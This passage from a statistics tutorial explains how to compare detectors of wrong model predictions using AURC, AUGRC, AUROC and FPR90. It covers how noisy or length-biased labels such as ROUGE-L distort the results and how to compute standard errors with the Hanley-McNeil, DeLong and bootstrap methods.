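
A short argument connects it to AUROC. Averaging over all coverages is the same as setting the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen prediction. AUGRC is then the chance that a second random prediction is wrong and less suspicious than the first. The second prediction is wrong with probability 1 − acc, and there are two cases:

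- The first prediction is right, with probability acc. The chance that the wrong one is less suspicious is 1 − AUROC.
- The first prediction is also wrong, with probability 1 − acc. Either of the two is equally likely to be less suspicious, so the chance is ½.

Adding the two cases gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)².

The first term measures bad ranking. The second is the AUGRC that even a perfect detector has, because some thresholds accept nearly all predictions. In the list of 30, the first term is 0.027 before and after the five corrections, since the 24 wrongly ordered pairs don't change. The second term drops from 0.056 to 0.014, so AUGRC falls from 0.082 to 0.041.

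Now compare two systems with larger test sets:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Ranking term | Accuracy term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | 0.0140 |
| Second system | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0071 | 0.0013 | 0.0084 |

Averaged over all thresholds, the first system misses 14 errors per 1,000 predictions and the second misses about eight, even though its AUROC is lower. The second also does better at a realistic threshold. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and a reviewer checks the 200 most suspicious of 1,000 predictions, about 24 errors remain undetected with the first system and about 15 with the second.

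For the house-number classifiers, the formula gives 0.00344 for the convolutional network and 0.00348 for the vision transformer. The transformer's higher accuracy almost exactly offsets its worse ranking.

AUGRC depends heavily on accuracy. The second system would still match the first if its AUROC were only 0.73, and a model with 98 percent accuracy would beat the first even with random suspicion scores, with an AUGRC of 0.010. AUGRC correctly ranks systems by how few errors they let through, but it is a poor guide to which detector is better, so a paper that reports it should also give accuracy and AUROC.

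AURC and AUGRC differ in how much weight they give an error at each level of confidence. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. AUGRC weights each error by G.

| Share of predictions with lower confidence than the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
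|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

The weights are similar for errors with low confidence. Near the top, AURC's weight keeps growing, while AUGRC's levels off at 1.

### Does the choice change which detector wins?

Traub and colleagues reran the earlier benchmark with 13 scores on the six datasets and ranked the scores by both AURC and AUGRC. They averaged the ranks over 500 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the test set) so that the differences wouldn't depend on a few test images. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, the DeepGamblers score ranked eighth by AURC but third by AUGRC.

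These changes show that the metrics disagree, but not which one is right. Some of the changes are also between scores with nearly equal AUGRCs. On the BREEDS dataset, six of the 13 scores had an AUGRC between 0.00686 and 0.00698, so a tiny difference could move a score several places. The conclusion about ConfidNet still holds under the new metric, since the dropout baseline has the better AUGRC on both CIFAR-10 (0.0046 against 0.0047) and CIFAR-100 (0.053 against 0.058).

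The most explicit defence of AURC's weighting comes from malware detection. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC as their main summary because they want the metric to emphasize confident errors. The system accepts these errors however strict the threshold, so they never reach an analyst. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that excess AURC still depends on the error rate, so they read it alongside F1, which measures how well the classifier finds malware.

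In a comparison of 16 confidence scores for Android malware classifiers, excess AURC and AUGRC ranked the scores very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is compatible with the results of Traub and colleagues, since two rankings can agree closely overall and still differ in their top three. The choice of classifier mattered more. The method with the highest F1 did not have the lowest excess AURC at any of the four monthly labelling budgets tested.

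The choice between AURC and AUGRC matters only when risk is averaged over coverage levels. At any fixed coverage, generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by the coverage, so both rank two systems in the same order. An operator who will accept only a small, very reliable share of predictions has reason to care about low coverage, which AURC emphasizes, but selective risk at the intended coverage would be more informative. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports selective risk at 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent coverage, along with AURC and AUROC. For a general comparison in which every accepted error does the same harm, AUGRC is easier to justify.

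Neither metric has become standard. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses AUGRC to choose between models. The latter notes that the method of calculating the area can change a comparison. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines agrees with the formula above and gives 0.082 for the list of 30, whereas summing the generalized risk at each step gives 0.088. The difference is the error rate divided by 2n, so it is negligible in the test set of 1,000.

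*UtilityBench* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that AURC ignores how harmful each error is. Two systems with errors at the same places in the ranking have the same AURC, even if one is most confident about a harmless error and the other about a dangerous one. The same is true of AUROC, and of AUGRC when it counts every error as 1. But Traub and colleagues' definition of AUGRC allows errors of different sizes, so an evaluator who knows how harmful each error is can include that in the score.

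### When AUROC is still the right measure

AUROC is a fair way to compare detectors of the same model's predictions, because each detector has to separate the same errors from the same correct predictions. The accuracy term in the AUGRC formula is then the same for every detector, so a higher AUROC always means a lower AUGRC. For a model with 90 percent accuracy, raising AUROC by 0.01 lowers AUGRC by 0.0009, or about one undetected error per 1,000 predictions. AURC can still rank the detectors differently because it gives extra weight to confident errors.

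Comparing two detectors by AUROC requires the underlying predictions to be identical, not just equally accurate. Two versions of a model can each make 100 errors on different inputs, and one set of errors may be much easier to detect. A probe that reads a frozen model's activations doesn't change the predictions, nor does a score calculated from the model's softmax output. Monte Carlo dropout or a method that samples several answers and returns the most common one may change them. Comparing the lists of right and wrong predictions for each detector is enough to check whether they differ.

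Retraining over time raises the same issue. Herzog and colleagues track each malware classifier's AUROC month by month to see whether its confidence score is getting worse, and argue that this separates decay in the score's ranking from decay in the classifier. The separation is incomplete because the classifiers and the incoming apps change from month to month, which changes the errors too. AUROC could fall because the score has deteriorated, or because retraining has removed the errors that were easiest to spot. It could rise because the classifier has started making more obvious mistakes.

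## When the labels of good and bad are themselves uncertain

AUROC and FPR90 both depend on labels marking which predictions are bad, and those labels can be wrong. Suppose someone mislabels the least suspicious right prediction in the list of 30 as wrong. The list then has 11 wrong and 19 right predictions. AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.79 and FPR90 rises from 0.35 to 0.63, although the predictions and their suspicion scores haven't changed.

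### Labelling free text

Labelling is hardest for free text, because a correct answer can take many forms. The cheapest method is to measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words, the usual version of the score is

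F1 = 2L / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

The evaluator then counts an answer as good if its score reaches a cut-off, such as 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives examples of how this goes wrong. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written gave the right year, 1813, in a 12-word sentence. The reference is just "1813", so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the answer counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

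An answer's length alone can determine its label. If the reference is one word, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so a cut-off of 0.3 marks every answer longer than five words as wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, the limit is three words. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies with cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 and reports that the best value differs between tasks and depends heavily on how wordy the answers are.

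Scoring software can also introduce errors. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that common implementations of two other overlap scores return zero if either text is too short, which means fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 and fewer than four for BLEU. Most reference answers in the question-answering datasets they examined have only one or two words.

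Another language model, used as a judge, can recognize a paraphrase of the reference answer. The evaluator gives it the question, the reference and the proposed answer, and asks whether the two answers mean the same thing. The result may depend on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt, and can change even when the evaluator repeats the same request.

Researchers usually check the other methods against human ratings. Santilli and colleagues collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. Models used as judges agreed with the raters best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer. That version ignores the answer's length, but a model can score higher on it by listing several possible answers.

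The evaluator also has to decide what to do with refusals. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of 3,610 questions, so this rule alone made 19 percent of the answers positives. Agnimo and colleagues left refusals out of their test of short factual answers. A detector that is good at spotting refusals would benefit from the first rule but not from the second.

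### Cut-offs for numerical outputs

A numerical prediction is rarely exactly right, so the evaluator has to decide how large an error makes it bad. Suppose the 30 predictions are estimates of delivery times, and an estimate is bad if it is off by more than 10 minutes. The two bad estimates with the lowest suspicion scores are off by 11 and 12 minutes, and the other eight by more than 15. Raising the cut-off to 15 minutes relabels those two as good. AUROC then rises from 0.88 to 0.97 and FPR90 falls from 0.35 to 0.14, even though the model and the detector haven't changed.

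This doesn't make 15 minutes the better cut-off, because the right value depends on how late a delivery can be before it causes trouble. The evaluator should choose it before seeing the results. Changing the cut-off also changes what is being detected, and a score that is good at finding huge errors may be poor at finding moderate ones.

Quality scores for long texts raise the same problem. Agnimo and colleagues scored long answers by the share of their claims that Wikipedia supports and by the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32. For AUROC, they counted any answer with a combined score below 0.5 as an error. They also measured how much the average quality rises as the system rejects the most suspicious answers. This measure needs no cut-off and distinguishes a quality of 0.49 from one of 0.05.

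### Random label mistakes

Let a be the share of predictions labelled bad that are really good, and b the share of predictions labelled good that are really bad. Assume that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the suspicion score, so that mislabelled good predictions have the same distribution of scores as other good predictions, and likewise for bad ones.

For a random pair of one prediction labelled bad and one labelled good, the chance that the first scores higher depends on which labels are right:

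- Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the chance is the true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong with probability ab. The pair is then the wrong way round, and the chance is 1 − true AUROC.
- Otherwise exactly one label is wrong. Both predictions belong to the same class, so the chance is ½.

Adding the cases gives

measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − ½).

Random mistakes therefore move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor. Santilli and colleagues point out that detectors of the same predictions keep their expected order, as long as the labels are better than chance (a + b below 1).

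Suppose a labeller mislabels 5 percent of each class in the test set of 1,000. The labeller then marks 45 of the 900 good predictions as bad and five of the 100 bad ones as good. Of the 140 predictions labelled bad, 45 are good, so a is 0.32. Of the 860 labelled good, five are bad, so b is 0.006. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.77 against these labels.

Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a simpler formula for labels that flip with probability p, which is (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p. It assumes equal numbers of good and bad predictions, and would give 0.86 here. The same rate of mistakes does much more damage when bad predictions are rare:

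| Error rate | a | b | Measured AUROC (true value 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.006 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.0005 | 0.56 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, most of the predictions labelled bad are really good, and an excellent detector looks almost useless.

The faulty labels distort FPR90 even more. Its true value in the equal-spread model is 0.30. To reach 90 percent recall on the faulty labels, the detector has to catch 126 of the 140 predictions labelled bad. Only 95 of the 140 are truly bad, so it also has to catch at least 31 good predictions, which score no higher than other good predictions. This requires a threshold so low that the measured FPR90 is 0.71. At that threshold, the detector catches 99 percent of the truly bad predictions.

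### Mistakes related to the score

Label mistakes can also favour one detector over another. Suppose the labeller labels every bad answer correctly but marks the 45 longest of the 900 good answers as bad. One detector uses answer length as its suspicion score and has a true AUROC of 0.70. Another has a true AUROC of 0.80, and its scores are unrelated to length.

The better detector's AUROC falls to 0.71 by the formula. The length detector's AUROC rises to about 0.81 in the equal-spread model, because it ranks all 45 mislabelled answers above every answer labelled good. The worse detector therefore appears better by 0.10, and a larger test set would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

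Santilli and colleagues argue that this happens in practice. One common suspicion score is the negative of the probability the model gave to its whole answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so longer answers tend to get higher suspicion scores. ROUGE-L also tends to mark longer answers as wrong.

One study tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four datasets and four models. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text-embedding similarity, but it came last when they came from models acting as judges.

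Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words, like length, could affect both the score and the label, by making an answer look more suspicious and reducing its overlap with the reference. They also warn against using one language model both as the judge and as part of the detector, because its mistakes may then affect both the labels and the scores. Xia and colleagues did this in the experiments for their survey, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered the questions, supplied the probabilities for several of the scores and judged which answers were correct.

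### Rescoring hallucination detectors

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the labels matter for published detectors. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B about 11,600 questions from three datasets. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L, using a cut-off of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, with no example answers in the prompt:

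| Suspicion score | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (spread of the model's hidden states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore (variation among sampled answers' hidden states) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (average improbability of the tokens) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place to first. The abstract describes performance drops of up to 45.9 percent. That figure is for perplexity and was calculated by dividing the drop by the lower value. The drop is 31 percent of the original value, 0.852.

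ROUGE-L's mistakes must be related to the scores, because random mistakes can't explain the table. ROUGE-L labelled 7.8 percent of these answers correct, and the judge labelled 39.0 percent correct. If the judge is right, at least 34 percent of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled bad were good. By the formula, random mistakes on that scale would reduce an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.65 or less, but semantic entropy's AUROC with ROUGE-L's labels was 0.836.

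An experiment with repetition suggests that length is the cause. Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, making them longer without adding information. On NQ-Open, AUROC with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

AUROC didn't always drop with the judge's labels. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama rose from 0.769 to 0.832. The gap narrowed for most detectors when the prompt included five short example answers, probably because the models then wrote answers closer in form to the references.

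The evidence for the judge's labels comes partly from a human check of 200 of Mistral's answers. Janiak and colleagues selected these answers for disagreements between the judge and ROUGE-L, so the sample exaggerates how often ROUGE-L is wrong overall. Agreement with the human labels was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The study also reports a recall of 95.7 percent for both methods, which is impossible if they disagree on every answer, so these figures are only a rough guide.

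A detector that depends on length may be using a real signal, not just benefiting from bad labels. Under the judge's labels, Mistral's wrong answers still tended to be longer. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. The link between length and unsupported statements on RAGTruth was also measured with human labels. Removing every effect of length could therefore remove some of that signal.

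### Several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating AUROC separately with several judging models and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between detectors. Averaging over four judges roughly halved that deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

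Averaging the AUROCs from several judges makes the result more stable, but it is still too close to 0.5. If each judge mislabels a random 5 percent of the 1,000 predictions, each judge's labels give an AUROC of about 0.77, and so the average is also about 0.77. Taking a majority vote on each label works better. With three judges who make independent mistakes, the majority is wrong on only 0.7 percent of predictions, and the measured AUROC is about 0.88.

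Neither method helps when the judges make the same mistake. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can check. A valid text may look nothing like the reference. Only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt produced detector rankings that correlated with those from exact checking.

They therefore also recommend tasks with exact checks, such as code that has to pass unit tests. These tasks don't need a judge, but a detector's result on code may not hold for open questions. Their Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess, combine results from many datasets into one score per detector, but don't correct the labels used to compute those results.

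### Human checks

Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with human ratings before using it on a new task. When few predictions are labelled bad, people can also check every prediction with that label. In the test set of 1,000 with random mistakes, this takes 140 checks. Moving the 45 mislabelled good predictions back to the right class returns the measured AUROC to 0.90 and FPR90 to 0.30. These checks correct the scores just as well when the labeller marks long answers as bad.

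The check takes much more work when a labeller marks nearly everything as bad. ROUGE-L, for example, marked 92 percent of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open as bad. The check also misses bad predictions labelled good. A random sample of the predictions labelled good can reveal some of these, but only 0.6 percent of that group are bad in the example, so a sample of 100 would more often than not contain none.

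If people check random samples of both groups, the evaluator can estimate a and b and correct the AUROC:

true AUROC = ½ + (measured AUROC − ½) / (1 − a − b).

Let R′ and F′ be the measured recall and false-positive rate at some threshold. The same reasoning gives the true values there:

recall = ((1 − b)R′ − aF′) / (1 − a − b)

false-positive rate = ((1 − a)F′ − bR′) / (1 − a − b).

To correct FPR90, the evaluator finds the threshold where the corrected recall is 90 percent. In the example, the measured recall at that threshold is 71 percent.

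These corrections are valid only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the suspicion score. The checked samples can also be used to test this. If good predictions labelled bad have clearly higher or lower scores than other good predictions, the formula doesn't apply.

### More than one labelling rule

Reporting results under several labelling rules shows whether a conclusion depends on the rule, and makes it harder to pick only the rule that gives the best results. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the labelling method that would most improve each detector's ranking. Perplexity was among the top three detectors in 12.5 percent of cases when labels came from the average of several judges, but in 44.4 percent with the most favourable labels.

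Agreement between labeling rules is weaker evidence when the rules are similar. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced their Llama judge with a Qwen model, the new judge marked fewer long answers as hallucinated, but the comparison of detectors hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of one judge, though the two could still share a bias. Agreement between a judge and a program that runs unit tests is more convincing, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

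## How precise each number is on one test set

Suppose we keep the model, the detector and the labels fixed and collect a new test set of 1,000 predictions, again with 100 errors. AUROC and FPR90 will change somewhat, because the new set contains different errors and different correct predictions. The standard error is the typical size of that change. It doesn't include variation from refitting the detector or splitting the data another way.

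### The standard error of AUROC

The test set of 1,000 has 90,000 pairs, but they aren't independent observations. Each bad prediction belongs to 900 pairs, so one error with a low suspicion score can put hundreds of them in the wrong order at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that accounts for the overlap:

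SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Here A is the AUROC, m is the number of bad predictions and n is the number of good ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random bad predictions both score above the same random good one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random bad prediction scores above two random good ones. Q₁ − A² measures how much pairs that share a good prediction tend to be ranked correctly or incorrectly together, and Q₂ − A² does the same for pairs that share a bad one. If the pairs were independent, only A(1 − A)/(mn) would remain, and the standard error would be 0.001, which is far too small.

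Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil suggest Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact if the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions. For an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, so

SE² = (0.09 + 99 × 0.0082 + 899 × 0.0426) / 90,000 = 0.00044

and the standard error is 0.021. A 95 percent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.86 to 0.94. Pairs that share a bad prediction account for 98 percent of the variance.

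Hanley and McNeil found that normal and gamma distributions give nearly the same standard errors as exponential ones. The agreement is looser when one class is much larger than the other. For normal scores with equal spread, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 0.832 and the standard error here is 0.016, so the exponential model's 0.021 is cautious. Its figure is higher because it gives the scores of bad predictions a much wider spread than those of good ones, so the result depends more on which bad predictions happen to be in the test set.

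The formula A(1 − A)/SE² converts the standard error into an equivalent number of independent pairs. The 90,000 pairs in the test set give about the same precision as 200 independent pairs. Hanley and McNeil make the same conversion for a reader who rated CT images from 109 patients, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-level scale. The reader's AUROC was 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032, about as precise as an estimate from 100 independent pairs.

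They also warn that the estimates are skewed. In their simulations, the tail towards 0.5 was longer, especially when the AUROC was close to 1 and fewer than about five of the equivalent pairs were in the wrong order. The test set of 1,000 has about 20 such pairs, so a symmetric interval is fine. GPT-4.1 nano's AUROC of 0.876 on the memory-loss cases, which came from seven errors and 101 right answers, has a standard error of about 0.086. Only about two of its equivalent pairs are in the wrong order, and a symmetric interval would run from 0.71 to 1.04, above the maximum possible AUROC of 1.

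### DeLong's method

The method that Elizabeth DeLong and her colleagues published in 1988 estimates the standard error from the ranked list itself, without assuming a distribution. Stata's *roctab*, a command for ROC analysis, uses it by default and offers Hanley and McNeil's formula as an option. The steps are:

1. For each bad prediction, calculate the share of good predictions it outranks, counting ties as half.
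2. For each good prediction, calculate the share of bad predictions that outrank it.
3. Take the sample variance of each set of shares. Divide the variance for the bad predictions by m and the variance for the good ones by n.
4. Add the two results and take the square root.

Both sets of shares average to the AUROC. In the list of 30, the ten wrong predictions have shares of 1 (five times), 0.95 (twice), 0.85, 0.65 and 0.40, which average 0.88. Their variance is 0.0407, and dividing by 10 gives 0.0041. The 20 right predictions have a variance of 0.0185, and dividing by 20 gives 0.0009. The standard error is √(0.0041 + 0.0009) = 0.071, close to the 0.076 from Hanley and McNeil's formula.

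The least suspicious error, with its share of 0.40, contributes about half of the total variance. Another sample of ten errors might contain none like it, or two. If the list had no wrongly ordered pairs, DeLong's method and Hanley and McNeil's formula would both give a standard error of zero, so a perfect AUROC would appear to have no uncertainty even if it came from only three errors.

### The bootstrap

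The bootstrap imitates the collection of fresh test sets by drawing from the one at hand. As MedCalc's *Bootstrapping* explains, each new sample has the same size as the original, and some cases appear in it twice or more while others don't appear at all. For the test set of 1,000, the procedure is:

1. Draw 100 predictions at random from the 100 bad ones, putting each back before the next draw.
2. Draw 900 from the 900 good ones in the same way.
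3. Recalculate AUROC and FPR90 on the new sample, finding the threshold for 90 percent recall again from scratch.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times or more.

The standard deviation of the resampled results estimates the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95 percent interval that can't go above 1. For FPR90, each resample needs its own threshold, because keeping the original one leaves out most of the uncertainty.

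Recent work on language models often uses this method. Agnimo and colleagues took standard deviations from 1,000 resamples for their uncertainty scores. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with test sets of 1,000 questions. But it also reports an AUROC of 0.804 ± 0.035 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, where 0.035 is the standard deviation across language models. That number measures how much the models differ, so a larger test set wouldn't shrink it towards zero. A paper should state what each ± value measures.

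### Why FPR90 has two sources of error

FPR90 is a share of the good predictions, but the test set's own errors determine its threshold, and a different sample of 100 errors would give a different threshold. The ordinary formula for the standard error of a share, √(F(1 − F)/n), leaves out this variation because it assumes the threshold was fixed in advance. With an FPR90 of 0.30 and 900 good predictions, the formula gives 0.015.

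The test set's recall at the chosen threshold is exactly 90 percent, but the detector's recall on all the errors it might meet is a little different. The typical difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. To convert this to false alarms, let s be the change in the false-positive rate per unit of recall at that point on the ROC curve. It is 1 divided by the curve's slope, or the density of good scores at the threshold divided by the density of bad scores. Errors and good predictions are separate samples, so the two variances add up:

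SE² = F(1 − F)/n + s² × 0.9 × 0.1/m.

In the equal-spread normal model with an AUROC of 0.90, the slope at 90 percent recall is 0.51, so s is about 2. Three points of recall therefore correspond to six points of false-positive rate, and

SE = √(0.0002 + 0.0035) = 0.061.

About 94 percent of the variance comes from having only 100 errors in the test set. The 95 percent interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.18 to 0.42, or 160 to 376 false alarms per 900 good predictions, which matters to an operator deciding how many reviewers to hire.

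For FPR95, the uncertainty in recall is smaller, at 2.2 points. But there are fewer errors around the lower threshold, and s rises to 3.8, so the standard error is 0.085.

A test set can measure FPR90 much more precisely for one detector than for another with the same AUROC. If the scores of bad predictions have half the spread of the scores of good ones, s is 0.8 and the standard error of FPR90 is 0.028. If they have twice the spread, s is 4.3 and the standard error is 0.13.

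With real scores, you can roughly estimate s from the ROC curve as (FPR95 − FPR85)/0.10. Only ten of the 100 errors lie in that range, so the estimate can easily be off by 30 percent. The bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of s.

In *Beyond Modified Transudates* (2026), a study of a blood-analyser index for diagnosing a viral disease in cats, the threshold was much less stable than the AUROC. Over 3,000 bootstrap samples, the middle 95 percent of AUROC values lay between 0.924 and 0.990. The best threshold, defined as the one that maximized recall minus the false-positive rate, ranged from 3.62 to 17.42, although in half of the samples it was between 6.17 and 6.36. Fixing recall at 90 percent is a different rule, but a few cases can move the threshold under that rule too.

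### The same formula in medical testing

Medical statisticians worked on this problem long before FPR90 became common in machine learning. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discuss the false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate as a summary of the ROC curve and show how to calculate its confidence limits. More often, researchers fix the specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) and measure the sensitivity, or recall.

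Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, write out the variance for that case, using an idea they credit to the statistician Kristian Linnet. If R is the sensitivity at a specificity of p, with m diseased and n healthy people, their formula is

variance = R(1 − R)/m + (f₁/f₀)² × p(1 − p)/n,

where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of diseased and healthy people's scores at the threshold. Exchanging the two classes, with p as the required recall, gives exactly the formula for FPR90.

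Linnet showed in 1987 that intervals which treat the threshold as fixed can be far too narrow. In the equal-spread example, such an interval runs only from 0.27 to 0.33. Intervals computed this way are meant to contain the true FPR90 in 95 percent of test sets, but would do so in about 37 percent.

Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023) study the specificity at a fixed sensitivity, which is 1 − FPR90 when the sensitivity is 90 percent. They note that its confidence interval is hard to calculate because the variance depends on the score densities, and that the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors can behave erratically even with a fixed threshold. They propose a different interval and an exact version of the bootstrap, which computes the distribution of results without random draws. According to its guide, *Estimating Specificity at Controlled Sensitivity, or Vice Versa*, their R package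 SenSpe outputs the two parts of the variance separately, so anyone using it on error detection can check whether most of the variance comes from having too few errors.

### The number of errors matters most

The formulas give these standard errors for a detector with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC column uses Hanley and McNeil's formula, and the other two use the equal-spread normal model.

| Bad predictions | Good predictions | AUROC | FPR90 | FPR95 |
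|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.029 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.021 | 0.059 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

Adding 9,000 good predictions to the test set of 1,000 barely reduces the standard errors. Adding 900 bad predictions as well cuts every standard error by about two thirds. A paper that reports only the size of its test set therefore leaves out the more important number, which is how many predictions were bad.

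A more accurate model needs a larger test set for the same reason. If the error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, the evaluator has to label about 10,000 predictions instead of 1,000 to find 100 errors.

If the labels already exist but the detector needs a lot of computation, as with methods that sample many answers to each question, the evaluator can also run it on only some of the correct predictions. Using all 100 errors and a random 200 of the 900 correct predictions raises the standard error of FPR90 only from 0.061 to 0.067, and that of AUROC from 0.021 to 0.022. The sample has to be random, because picking easy or suspicious predictions would bias both metrics.

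In the table, FPR90 is more precise than FPR95 on a small test set. FPR95 needs about 200 errors to reach the standard error of 0.061 that FPR90 has with 100. But FPR95 is also larger and changes more when a detector improves, so the practical advantage of FPR90 is smaller than the standard errors suggest. In the equal-spread model, raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92 lowers FPR90 by 0.058 and FPR95 by 0.067. Those improvements are 0.9 and 0.8 standard errors, while the change in AUROC is 1.3. If each detector were tested on a separate set with 100 errors, none of the three metrics would reliably show the improvement, though testing both detectors on the same predictions usually helps.

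An operator who can't accept missing 10 percent of errors should collect more errors and measure FPR95, even though FPR90 is more precise on the same test set.

### High scores from random detectors

When errors are very scarce, even a useless detector can get a high AUROC by chance. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* tested random scores on class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99, with 100 runs for each ratio. The average AUROC stayed around 0.5, but at the most extreme ratios, the runs above that average averaged about 0.75.

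The paper attributes this to imbalance and doesn't state how many predictions each run contained. A single positive case in each run would produce the figure of 0.25. Random scores are equally likely to put that case anywhere in the ranking, so AUROC is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the results above 0.5 average 0.75, which is 0.25 above 0.5. Runs of 100 predictions at a ratio of 1:99 would fit, since each would contain one positive case.

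Hanley and McNeil's formula separates the effect of imbalance from the effect of having few positives. With random scores it reduces to

SE² = (m + n + 1) / (12mn).

| Bad predictions | Good predictions | Standard error of a random detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.03 |

All three test sets have an error rate of 1 percent, but a random detector reaches an AUROC of 0.75 about a quarter of the time on the smallest set and practically never on the largest. The size of the smaller class determines the precision, whether that class is the good or the bad predictions, so balancing a test set by throwing away good predictions wouldn't help. In the trivia experiment described earlier, the Qwen model gave five right answers and 195 wrong ones. With those counts, a random detector's AUROC has a standard error of 0.13, and about one random detector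 in 35 would exceed 0.75.

### Bootstrap intervals with few errors

The bootstrap needs no formula for the densities, but it can't make up for missing errors. The list of 30 is short enough to work out what it does. FPR90 depends on the second least suspicious of the ten errors in each resample. If the good predictions stay as they are, the possible results are:

| FPR90 in the resample | Share of resamples |
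|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.15 | 23% |
| 0.35 | 36% |
| 0.60 | 26% |

The results jump between a few values because the threshold can only equal the score of one of the ten observed errors. Resampling the good predictions as well makes the jumps less distinct and gives a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.75, which is reasonable given how little information ten errors give about FPR90.

With fewer than ten errors, FPR90 depends only on the least suspicious one, so the bootstrap can be misleading as well as imprecise. For GPT-4.1 nano's seven errors, about 66 percent of resamples contain that error and keep the same threshold. The other 34 percent leave it out, which raises the threshold and makes the detector look better. No resample can contain an error less suspicious than those observed, although a new test set easily could. The interval therefore reflects how a different set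 of errors could lower FPR90, but not how it could raise it. With so few errors, it's more informative to list how many good predictions outrank each error.

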